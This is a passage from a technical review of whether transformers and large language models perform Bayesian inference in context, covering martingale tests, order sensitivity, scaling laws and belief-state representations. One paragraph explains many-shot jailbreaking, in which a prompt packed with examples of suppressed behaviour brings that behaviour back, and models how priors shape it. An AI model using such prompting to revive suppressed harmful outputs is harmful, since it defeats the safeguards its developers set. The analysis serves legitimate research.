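| Balls and urns: predict the type of the next ball drawn from an urn | Compares the draws with every urn in the training data | Counts each type in the prompt and adds one to each count |
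| Linear regression: predict the next output | Averages the training tasks, weighted by fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification: label a noisy copy of an item in the prompt | Looks up similar items from training and ignores the prompt | Copies the labels of similar items in the prompt |

Their model of a trained network is a weighted average of the two predictors:

prediction = s × memorising + (1 − s) × generalising, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−η)).

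The score η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor. After N training steps on D tasks,

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔC(D).

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is how much more complex it is, since it has to store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity as the compressed size of its code and stored data, then raise that size to a power β.

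This is Bayes' rule applied to the training process, with the two predictors as hypotheses. Simplicity determines the prior odds, and the training data supply the evidence. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence accumulate more slowly than it would for an ideal learner, because neural networks use their data inefficiently. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. The loss term grows with N and eventually overtakes it, and the network starts to memorise. Setting η to zero gives the time at which this happens:

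N* = (ΔC / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks make ΔC larger and ΔL smaller, and both changes delay the crossover. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would make the delay 16 times as long. A network trained on very many tasks might therefore appear to generalise permanently only because training stopped before the crossover.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model's three free parameters, α, β and γ, separately for each of 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and dimension. Each combination covered 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They fitted on 80 per cent of the conditions and tested the result on the other 20 per cent. An earlier method fitted a separate weight for every condition, which would have required over 900 parameters for many of the combinations.

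The model fitted the transformers' predictions closely. On average, it explained 97 per cent of their variation in linear regression, the rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns, and agreement was 0.92 in classification. The weight s also had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with how near each network was to the memorising predictor. Wider networks had a lower fitted β, meaning a smaller penalty for complexity, which agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that a larger network can need more tasks before it generalises.

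The fit also depended on two adjustments. The model doesn't describe the start of training, so Wurgaft and colleagues excluded that period, using a cut-off they chose by judgement. In three of the classification combinations, the compressed sizes failed to explain why networks memorised when there were few tasks, so the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five. With a constant learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), some networks also stopped partway towards the memorising predictor, although the model predicts that they should reach it. Lowering the rate during training could fix this, but small differences elsewhere in the procedure could undo the improvement.

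### Is the threshold permanent?

In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor during training, but it approached the memorising predictor faster. They dispute Raventós and colleagues' belief that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had measured only the distance from ridge regression, which would not show the faster approach to the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to start memorising eventually, though perhaps only after a very long time.

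This is an extrapolation from runs of 100,000 steps, and 512 tasks is well below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found even for their small network. The papers also use different networks and noise levels, so their thresholds may differ. Balls and urns provides more direct evidence, because the training needed to see the change to memorising grew much longer as the number of tasks rose, from 2 million steps for 256 tasks to 10 million for 512.

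In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) find evidence of two thresholds instead of one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can memorise the K chains and identify which one produced the prompt, or it can count the transitions between states in the prompt and predict from those counts. Identification needs a shorter prompt but works only for chains the network has memorised.

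When K is below the lower threshold, the network memorises the chains and never learns to predict directly from the counts, although it does learn to use pairs of states to identify the chain. Above that threshold, it learns to predict from the counts before it can memorise the chains. If K is between the two thresholds, the network later memorises them. The period of generalisation before then grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance between K and the upper threshold, so halving that distance makes the period about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above the upper threshold, the network generalises indefinitely because it can't reliably store and retrieve the chains.

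On their account, the lower threshold depends on which solution develops faster, and the upper one depends on how much the network can represent. Both groups could then be partly right, since generalisation could be temporary at one level of diversity and permanent at another. But no finite experiment can confirm that a network will generalise forever, and Gibson and colleagues present the permanent phase as a hypothesis.

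### Prompts that no training task fits

In the regression experiments, at least one reasonable prior covers the new tasks. The case is harder when every hypothesis is wrong. *A Research Question*, a note on HackMD, gives an example with two symbols, here called A and B. In each training sequence, the probability of A is either 2/3 or 1/3. In the test sequence, A appears half the time.

Each A doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each B halves them. After 100 symbols of the test sequence, the two counts differ by about 8 on average, which gives odds of 256 to 1 for one hypothesis or the other. The Bayesian forecast is then very close to 2/3 or 1/3, although the right answer is 1/2. A forecaster that stayed undecided between the hypotheses would do better, and so would *tempered* Bayesian inference, which gives each observation less weight. With a quarter of the usual weight, the odds are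 only 4 to 1 and the forecast is 0.6 or 0.4.

Such sequences are rare in training, so the training loss barely constrains which of these things a network does. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found in small-scale experiments (*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks*) that their transformers were less likely than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the training mixture, which could be an advantage when all the components are wrong.

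They also found that transformers can combine learned rules in new ways even when the Bayesian posterior is undefined. The posterior is undefined when every training hypothesis gives the prompt a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero.

In an experiment in *Position* (2024), researchers trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave it prompts that break this pattern, for instance by putting a b before an a. No continuation can repair the order, but the network can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. It did so for 43.7 per cent of such prompts, while an untrained network never did. These prompts have probability zero in training, so the loss does not favour any way of completing them. *Position* attributes the result to inductive biases, the tendencies of the architecture and training method to favour some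 solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

*Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a closely related study, suggests that transformers learn general algorithms in addition to fitting the training mixture. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain the behaviour they observed.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) is more favourable to the Bayesian account. Its transformers also combined elements of their training examples in new ways, and the posterior they had learned to approximate explained many of these cases. However, when the true function lay outside the prior, their predictions tended to converge on a wrong answer, as the memorising predictor's do in the slope example. When the prompt was impossible under the prior, the transformers became less predictable.

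An unfamiliar combination isn't enough to refute the Bayesian account, because the prior might already include that combination. Ujváry and colleagues' conclusion is also compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' model, which uses a preference for simplicity in addition to the training data. But that model doesn't yet explain the strings of a's and b's. Explaining them would require a broader prior, perhaps over separate rules for order and number, and that prior would have to explain why the network failed on more than half the prompts and succeeded on the rest.

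### Choosing the prior after the fact

A researcher who picks the prior after seeing the network's answer can call almost any answer Bayesian. Suppose a network sees the single example x = 1, y = 1 and estimates a slope of 0.5. Ridge regression with a prior variance of 1 gives 0.80, but a prior variance of 0.25 gives 0.5. An estimate of 0.95 would need a variance of 4.75. Some variance fits every estimate between 0 and 1, so finding one that matches the network's estimate on this prompt does not explain that estimate.

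The choice of prior affects what we should expect on later prompts. With a prior variance of 0.25, the estimate after ten identical examples should be 0.91. A network that gives 0.60 has some other prior or isn't following Bayes' rule. A prior fitted to one set of prompts can therefore explain the network's behaviour on others if it keeps predicting that behaviour correctly.

De Finetti's theorem, which Aswadi and colleagues use to justify their method, generalizes this point. If a network's forecasts define a sequence that is exchangeable at any length, they are exactly the posterior predictive under some prior. Calling such a network "Bayesian under some prior" therefore amounts to claiming that its forecasts are exchangeable. This can be false, since a network's forecasts may depend on the order of its examples, but it doesn't identify which prior the network has or explain why.

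Raventós and colleagues' experiment is less open to this charge than it may seem. The researchers fixed the bell curve before training, and because they knew the noise variance, ridge regression had no adjustable setting. The Laplace experiment shows that changing this distribution changes the estimator the network learns. But the researchers couldn't derive in advance the number of tasks at which the network would switch from one prior to the other.

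Wurgaft and colleagues' model addresses this gap, and some of its predictions go beyond the data used to fit it. It predicted the networks' behaviour in the held-out conditions. It also implied that the time before a network starts memorising should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The experiments showed this growth, although the last two crossovers came later than predicted. The multiplication by five is weaker evidence because the researchers introduced it after seeing the model fail.

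Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model to sequences from training tasks, and they name extending it to unfamiliar tasks as a next step. The model is also limited on new tasks because its weight s depends on the training run but not on the prompt, whereas a full Bayesian calculation would also treat the prompt as evidence about which prior to use. In the slope example with equal weights on the two predictors, the model's formula gives an estimate of 1.40, halfway between 1.99 and 0.80. But an output of 1 is 4.4 times as probable under the bell-curve prior as under a prior with only the slopes −1 and 2. Updating on this lowers the memorising predictor's weight from 0.50 to 0.18 and the estimate to 1.02. The two calculations nearly agree when the prompt comes from a familiar task and both predictors do well, so an experiment would need new tasks to distinguish the calculations.

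## Do large language models update on examples as a Bayesian would?

Nobody knows the mixture of tasks in a large language model's training text, so researchers can't calculate an exact Bayesian forecast to compare with the model's, as they can for small transformers. But they can test for properties that all Bayesian forecasters share, whatever their priors, when the order of the data carries no information.

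### A test that needs no prior

Repeated flips of one coin are exchangeable, because the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. De Finetti's theorem concerns a forecaster that treats sequences this way at every length. Its probabilities always have the form

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) × π(θ) dθ,

where θ is a hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias, and π is a prior over it. The converse also holds, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. For data of this kind, a forecaster is therefore as-if Bayesian exactly when its forecasts are exchangeable.

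Researchers can't check every order of every sequence, so they test the martingale property, which follows from exchangeability. Suppose a forecaster has seen ten coin flips.

1. Under exchangeability, swapping flips 11 and 12 changes no probability, so the forecaster must give both flips the same chance of heads.
2. Its present forecast for flip 12 is the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing flip 11, weighted by the chances it now gives to heads and tails.
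3. That average must therefore equal its present forecast for flip 11.

With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, the Bayesian forecast is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.667. A researcher can now let the forecaster generate flip 11 itself and read its next forecast, which is 9/13 = 0.692 after heads and 8/13 = 0.615 after tails. The average is

0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667.

A self-generated flip gives no information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the forecast on average. Suppose a language model also starts at 0.667, but moves to 0.75 after heads and 0.62 after tails. Its average forecast is then 0.707, so it has drifted up by 0.04 without receiving any data.

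Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate such drift with a hypothetical medical trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50 so it can decide whether to stop early. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for one patient can depend on how many other patients it has generated first. They call this an "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its predictions by querying itself.

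### From Llama 2 to GPT-4

Falck and colleagues tested six models: Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used three kinds of artificial data: lists of coin flips with a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of heads, lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and lists of patients described in words. Among the patients, 70 per cent of those with a symptom had a disease, compared with 30 per cent of those without the symptom.

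After each prompt, the model generated more data of the same kind, and the researchers calculated three statistics from many such runs:

- *Drift in the average* compares the values at the start of a generated run with those later on.
- *Correlation with the past* measures whether a generated item predicts the difference between the next item and a later one. Under the martingale property it can't, because both have the same expected value.
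- *Spread between runs* measures how much the estimated bias of the coin varies from one run to another. It reflects the model's uncertainty about the coin and should shrink as the prompt gets longer.

A model passed the drift and correlation tests if its results fell within the range that contained 95 per cent of a Bayesian program's results under the same procedure.

| Data | Items in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
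|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patients | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models reported, both deviated |

The spread between runs also departed from the Bayesian pattern. An efficient learner's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so four times as many examples should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank more slowly than that for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate and also did best on the other two statistics for coin flips.

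Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their evidence from long runs is weaker, because occasional lapses accumulate. A model that follows Bayes' rule but has a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each step will lapse at least once in 22 per cent of runs of 25 items and 63 per cent of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues make the same argument, so they concentrated on short runs and removed outliers. Accumulated lapses are a less convincing explanation for the failures on numbers and patients, which came from fairly short runs.

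GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the older GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, further training to follow requests, may be responsible. A workshop paper, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), fits this explanation. It covers only models without instruction tuning, from five families, and finds that larger and more capable models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given evidence.

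### What order sensitivity costs

Reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's forecast, which can't happen to a Bayesian with exchangeable data. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this and ask how much the changes cost in log loss. They compare the model's forecasts with a Bayesian program's and split the average excess loss into two parts:

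average excess loss of one order = excess loss of the forecast averaged over orders + cost of using a single order.

Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.667, and a model gives 0.600 when the prompt lists the flips in one order and 0.733 in another. The average of the two forecasts equals the Bayesian forecast, so it has no excess loss. Using only one order gives an average excess loss of 0.015 bits per forecast, which is small compared with the 0.918 bits of loss that even the Bayesian expects on such a flip. If the two forecasts were 0.900 and 0.433, their average would still match the Bayesian forecast, but the average excess loss from using one order would be about 0.22 bits. If a model's individual forecasts have low excess loss, they therefore can't vary widely between orders very often.

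Chlon and colleagues measured these quantities on two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. After 256 coin flips, the excess loss was 0.020 bits per forecast for the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022. (The researchers mixed 1 per cent of a uniform forecast into each prediction, so that no symbol had a probability near zero.)

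After 256 flips, however, almost any sensible rule gives nearly the Bayesian forecast, including one that repeats the share of heads so far. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with this frequency rule on shorter prompts. After four examples with four possible symbols, the smaller model's averaged forecast was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the frequency rule's, by 0.76 bits. Much of that gap must come from the very low probability that the frequency rule gives to symbols that haven't yet appeared. The models did not consistently outperform a rule that adds one to every count, but that rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

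The sensitivity comes from the way a transformer receives the positions of its tokens. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with several kinds of position signal and with none. Without a signal, reordering a prompt changed nothing beyond rounding error. They also restarted the position count at each example in prompts to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On a Bayesian prediction task, this reduced the variance between orders by a factor of 21, while the loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task where the first example carried the relevant information, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660. A model can't discard positions without doing worse on the many tasks that depend on them.

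Order sensitivity harms predictions more in some cases than in others. On 1,200 exam questions from a standard benchmark, averaging over 16 orders of the eight examples lowered the loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and had no detectable effect on accuracy. When the prompt contained a set of evidence passages, averaging over their orders lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for the smaller Qwen2.5 but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

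"Bayesian in expectation" describes a forecast averaged over orderings of the examples, which most users never see because they put their examples in one order and read one answer. The low excess losses on coin flips show that a single order usually gives nearly the right forecast on simple data. The forecasts are still not exchangeable, however, and order can matter a great deal on a few prompts even when the average excess loss is low.

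### Drift that settles

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, a more common task for language models than imitating a coin. They asked a model the same question repeatedly, adding each answer to the text before asking again. Because there are few options, they could read the exact probability of each one at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

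On a commonsense question, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift largely disappeared when the researchers began the list with five answers that the model had given independently. Fine-tuning Llama and another open model, OLMo-3-7B, to make their early forecasts match their later ones also reduced the drift.

The settled probabilities weren't always better. Without the independent answers, Llama's repeated answers were right on 50 per cent of the commonsense questions, compared with 78 per cent when the researchers asked each question once in the usual way. Starting with five independent answers brought the figure back to 78 per cent. The settled probabilities may therefore reflect the unusual request to keep answering as much as any stable belief about the question.

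A stable average doesn't prove the martingale property either, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that after five answers, half of the runs give option A a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 0.4, for an average of 0.6. If the high runs always fall to 0.7 at the next step and the low runs always rise to 0.5, the average stays at 0.6. But the forecast moves predictably in every run, which violates the property.

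A proper test must start from one history and compare the present forecast with the average of later forecasts. Kim and colleagues also ran this test, starting from some of the most probable histories, and again found that the drift shrank later in the sequence. This is better evidence than the levelling of the overall average, but it covers only a few histories.

A forecaster can satisfy the martingale property everywhere without being exchangeable. One example multiplies its forecast of heads by 0.9 after each flip and adds 0.1 if the result was heads. From 0.667 it moves to 0.700 or 0.600, and the weighted average is still 0.667. The same is true from any starting point, so the martingale property always holds. But heads followed by tails leads to 0.630, while tails followed by heads leads to 0.640. Because recent flips count for more, no prior over a fixed bias can reproduce these forecasts.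 Statisticians call the resulting sequences conditionally identically distributed, a weaker condition than exchangeability.

### Newer models and written-out reasoning

OLMo-3-7B, the newest model in these martingale tests, dates from 2025. Work published in 2026 has mostly compared models' probabilities directly with a known posterior.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and asked them to predict the next result after each flip. The models' forecast probability of heads usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often moved too little, staying near 0.5, and the larger ones often moved too far, towards 0 or 1. An unusual prior over the coin's bias could explain an extreme forecast after three flips, but it could hardly explain one after 100 flips with about 75 heads, because almost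 any such prior would by then give a forecast near 0.75.

Some of the smaller models gave visibly different forecasts when Samanta and colleagues put the whole sequence of flips in a single prompt instead of a running conversation.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, included models released in 2026 in their tests. They first checked whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other, using the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If someone gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each outcome that pays 1 if it wins. The two bets cost 1.10 in total, but the bookmaker will pay back only 1.

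The researchers asked for probabilities of related political, economic and social events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, an open model from 2026. A model can evidently keep its numbers consistent with those already in the text, but its answers in separate conversations don't come from one shared set of beliefs.

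Filbry and colleagues then tested how accurately models update. The prompt described an invented world of proteins and gave eight possible classes, a prior over them, and the exact probabilities of every experimental result. The model chose experiments, saw the results and stated its posterior. None of the five models tested updated accurately without a reasoning mode, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Without it, all five ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

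With reasoning switched on, the three newer models (versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) came very close to the exact posterior in the simpler worlds. They reconstructed the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule, with only occasional arithmetic slips. In harder worlds, where the likelihood has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

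These good results concern a different process from the one in Xie and colleagues' theory. A model that writes down a prior, multiplies it by a likelihood and normalises the result is doing explicit Bayesian inference, at least if its answer depends on those steps. A reader can find the prior in the model's text and check the multiplication. The failures without reasoning are more relevant to implicit inference, because the model has to produce the posterior directly. But stating eight probabilities is a different task from predicting the next item in a list, so a model that does it badly could still predict well.

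### The shape of the learning curve

If a model infers a task from its examples, Bayes' rule also predicts how quickly its forecasts should improve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive the predicted curve. Suppose that the task behind the examples has prior probability ρ₊ and gives each example a probability P₊, while the alternatives have prior probability ρ₋ and give it P₋. After n examples, the probability of the next one is

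(ρ₊ × P₊ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ₋ × P₋ⁿ⁺¹) / (ρ₊ × P₊ⁿ + ρ₋ × P₋ⁿ).

For a traveller who keeps taking the cheap train, P₊ is 0.881, P₋ is 0.119 and both priors are 0.5. The formula gives 0.500, 0.790, 0.867 and 0.879, the same forecasts as the two-train program. For language models, Arora and colleagues multiply n in the exponents by an efficiency K, because one example may count for more or less than one full update.

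They fitted this curve and three alternatives with no Bayesian motivation. One set of tests used small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial dataset from Xie and colleagues. Another used seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives each curve's error relative to the average probability, so lower is better.

| Curve | GINC, fitted to all points | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama models |
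|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |

On the artificial data, the Bayesian curve was best at predicting the rest of a measured curve from its beginning. Otherwise the four curves are close, and most differences on the Gemma and Llama models aren't statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with the models' behavior but not proved.

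The fitted parameters give the Bayesian curve some further support. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which matches GINC, where the five concepts are equally common. Longer examples, which contain more information, led to a higher fitted efficiency. A power law has no parameters to check in this way.

Arora and colleagues use the curve to study post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers encourage some behaviours and suppress others. In many-shot jailbreaking, attackers fill the prompt with many examples of a suppressed behaviour, which can sometimes bring it back. The formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose post-training reduces the prior for "price" from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. With the same values of P₊ and P₋, the posterior for "price" then reaches one half after about 4.6 cheap choices instead of about 2.3. Each further hundredfold cut adds only another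 2.3 examples. If post-training instead reduced P₊ to 0.5, the forecast could never exceed 0.5, however many examples the prompt contained.

In GINC, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers on documents from one of the five concepts. After enough fine-tuning, the fitted prior moved abruptly to that concept, with larger models needing more. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, had a broader effect. It also lowered the probabilities within the concepts, including the favoured one, and all four curves then fitted less well.

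Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning. The tuned version had a lower fitted prior for harmful replies and for several undesirable personality traits. With enough examples, the fitted posterior still approached its maximum in both versions. They take these results as evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but leaves the model's knowledge of them intact.

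Examples can bring back suppressed behaviour, and this is visible in the raw probabilities without the Bayesian curve. The explanation in terms of priors depends on that curve, but other curves fit about as well. A lower fitted prior may therefore reflect only that the behaviour takes longer to return, rather than anything stored in the network.

### A Bayesian who expects order to matter

One can object that the martingale tests ask for the wrong thing. A language model gives a probability to every text by multiplying its forecasts:

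p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Each forecast is then the result of conditioning this joint distribution on the text so far. In that sense every such model follows the rules of probability, including the one that drifts from 0.667 to 0.707. In the derivation of the martingale property, the averaging in step 2 holds for any joint distribution. Only step 1, which swaps the two flips, can fail, and it fails for the drifting model because that model gives flip 12 a higher chance of heads than flip 11.

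An exact Bayesian can also fail the martingale test. Suppose she believes that someone is flipping one of two coins, one with a 75 per cent chance of heads and the other with a 25 per cent chance, and has a 10 per cent chance of switching coins before each flip. After some data, she gives a probability of 0.833 that the next flip uses the 75 per cent coin, so she forecasts heads with probability 0.667. For the flip after that, she allows for a switch, so her probability for the 75 per cent coin falls to 0.833 × 0.9 + 0.167 × 0.1 = 0.767, and her forecast falls to 0.633. She fails the test because the two forecasts differ, even though she has made no mistake.

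Order matters in nearly all text, so a language model could reasonably resemble a Bayesian who expects the order of examples to matter. Xie and colleagues' theory also assumes that order matters, because it models documents as the output of hidden Markov models. A failed martingale test therefore refutes the narrower claim that a model treats the examples in its prompt as independent draws from one fixed source, but not their theory.

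Falck and colleagues' statistical argument doesn't rule out this kind of prior either, because it applies only to forecasters who already believe that the coin is fixed. They point out that with enough data, all reasonable Bayesian models of a fixed coin give nearly the same test results, so an odd prior over the coin's bias can't explain a failure.

However, every next-token predictor conditions on its own joint distribution, even an untrained network with random weights, so calling a model Bayesian for this reason does not predict how it behaves. An expectation about order, like any prior chosen after the fact, explains a failure only if it also predicts the model's forecasts on new prompts.

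A model that has learned when order matters should be sensitive to order in some tasks and not in others. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests this on language models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three items, and the order of earlier trials carried no information. Shuffling those trials 50 times hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, people chose between rewards at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling these trials changed the predictions, as expected.

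The models may have learned this difference from fine-tuning on the experiments, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose model can infer it from the prompt alone. But it does show that order sensitivity needn't be a permanent flaw in trained transformers.

Whether a model is incoherent, or coherent but working from the wrong assumptions, matters less in Falck and colleagues' clinical trial, because the company designed the trial so that the order of the patients carries no information. A model that predicts systematic differences between patient 100 and patient 51 will mislead the company either way, and would need a different prior or clearer instructions before anyone could rely on the patients it generates.

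## Does the network's internal state hold a posterior?

The martingale and learning-curve tests use only a model's forecasts, so passing all of them would show at most that the model is as-if Bayesian. To find an encoded posterior, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when turning a prompt into a forecast.

### What would count

First, the posterior must be readable from the activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple formula (often a weighted sum of activations) fitted to predict a known quantity. For the two-train network, a probe should output 0.881 after one cheap choice and 0.982 after two.

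In that example, though, a probe could work out the posterior from a stored forecast, so the activations should also separate histories that call for different beliefs but the same forecast. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. One who sees "10" knows only that the next symbol is one of the two fixed ones. Both observers give the next symbol a one-half probability of being 0. But if it is 0, the symbol after it must be 0 for the first observer and 1 for the second. A predictor that kept only its current forecast couldn't distinguish these cases.

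*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) formalizes this requirement as a belief state, which is any summary of the past that predicts the entire future as well as the full past does. A belief state is therefore a sufficient statistic.

The outputs must also depend on the pattern as Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, resetting the two-train network's tally must change its forecast by the amount the rule gives.

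### A triangle of beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens, here called A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces that state's favourite token with probability 0.85, or either of the others with probability 0.075. The network sees only the tokens. A Bayesian observer who knows the process would have these beliefs about its current state:

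| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Seeing an A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself nearer to one corner, and B and C do the same for the other corners. Repeating these steps produces copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

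The researchers looked for this shape in the residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that a transformer carries from layer to layer at each position. They used ordinary linear regression to predict the three probabilities from these numbers, and the predictions reproduced the fractal closely.

They also ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't just a product of the architecture. This check matters because the memory of Mikulik and colleagues' untrained network could already be translated into the Bayesian state. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers assigned the same beliefs to the wrong histories, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so it couldn't have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

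But the next-token probabilities in Mess3 determine the belief, as in the two-train example, so a network that stored only its forecast would contain the same information. Shai and colleagues' second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about this process, and many of them lead to the same forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between forecasts (R² of 0.31).

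In this case the probe needed the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues point out that the last layer only has to support the next prediction, so distinctions that matter only for later predictions can disappear before that layer. They also say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, while attention combines all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a transformer with a single layer deals with this. On Mess3, they found one fractal after the attention step and a different one after the feed-forward step that follows it. Only the second matched the Bayesian beliefs. The first closely followed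 a simpler formula:

belief = starting belief + the sum, over all tokens so far, of (belief given that token alone − starting belief).

Each token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every later step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. Suppose x is 0.15 and each state produces its most likely token with probability 0.6. One A then raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.600, a correction of 0.267. After a second A, the first correction has shrunk to 0.147, so the formula gives 0.747, close to the exact posterior of 0.735. After a long run of As, the formula approaches 0.926 while the posterior approaches only 0.818, because the formula computes each correction as if its token were the only evidence. The feed-forward step moves these values towards the correct ones.

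The formula also predicted that a single attention head shouldn't be able to reproduce the corrections when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the corrections alternate in sign, and attention weights can't be negative. In the experiments, a one-head network did perform worse in this case, and adding a second head solved the problem. The formula fits best when tokens are only moderately informative, and Piotrowski and colleagues have no equation for the feed-forward step.

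These networks learned one fixed process. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses tasks in which the hidden rule changes with every sequence, so memorising answers is infeasible. In one task, the network receives a random one-to-one matching of 20 symbols, one pair at a time. After 12 pairs, 8 possible partners remain for the next symbol, so the Bayesian prediction has an entropy of 3 bits. The transformer's entropy differed from the Bayesian value by 0.003 bits on average. In another task, each sequence begins with a description of a newly drawn hidden Markov model. The average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits over 50 steps. A network of similar size with neither attention nor recurrence had an error of about 0.4 bits.

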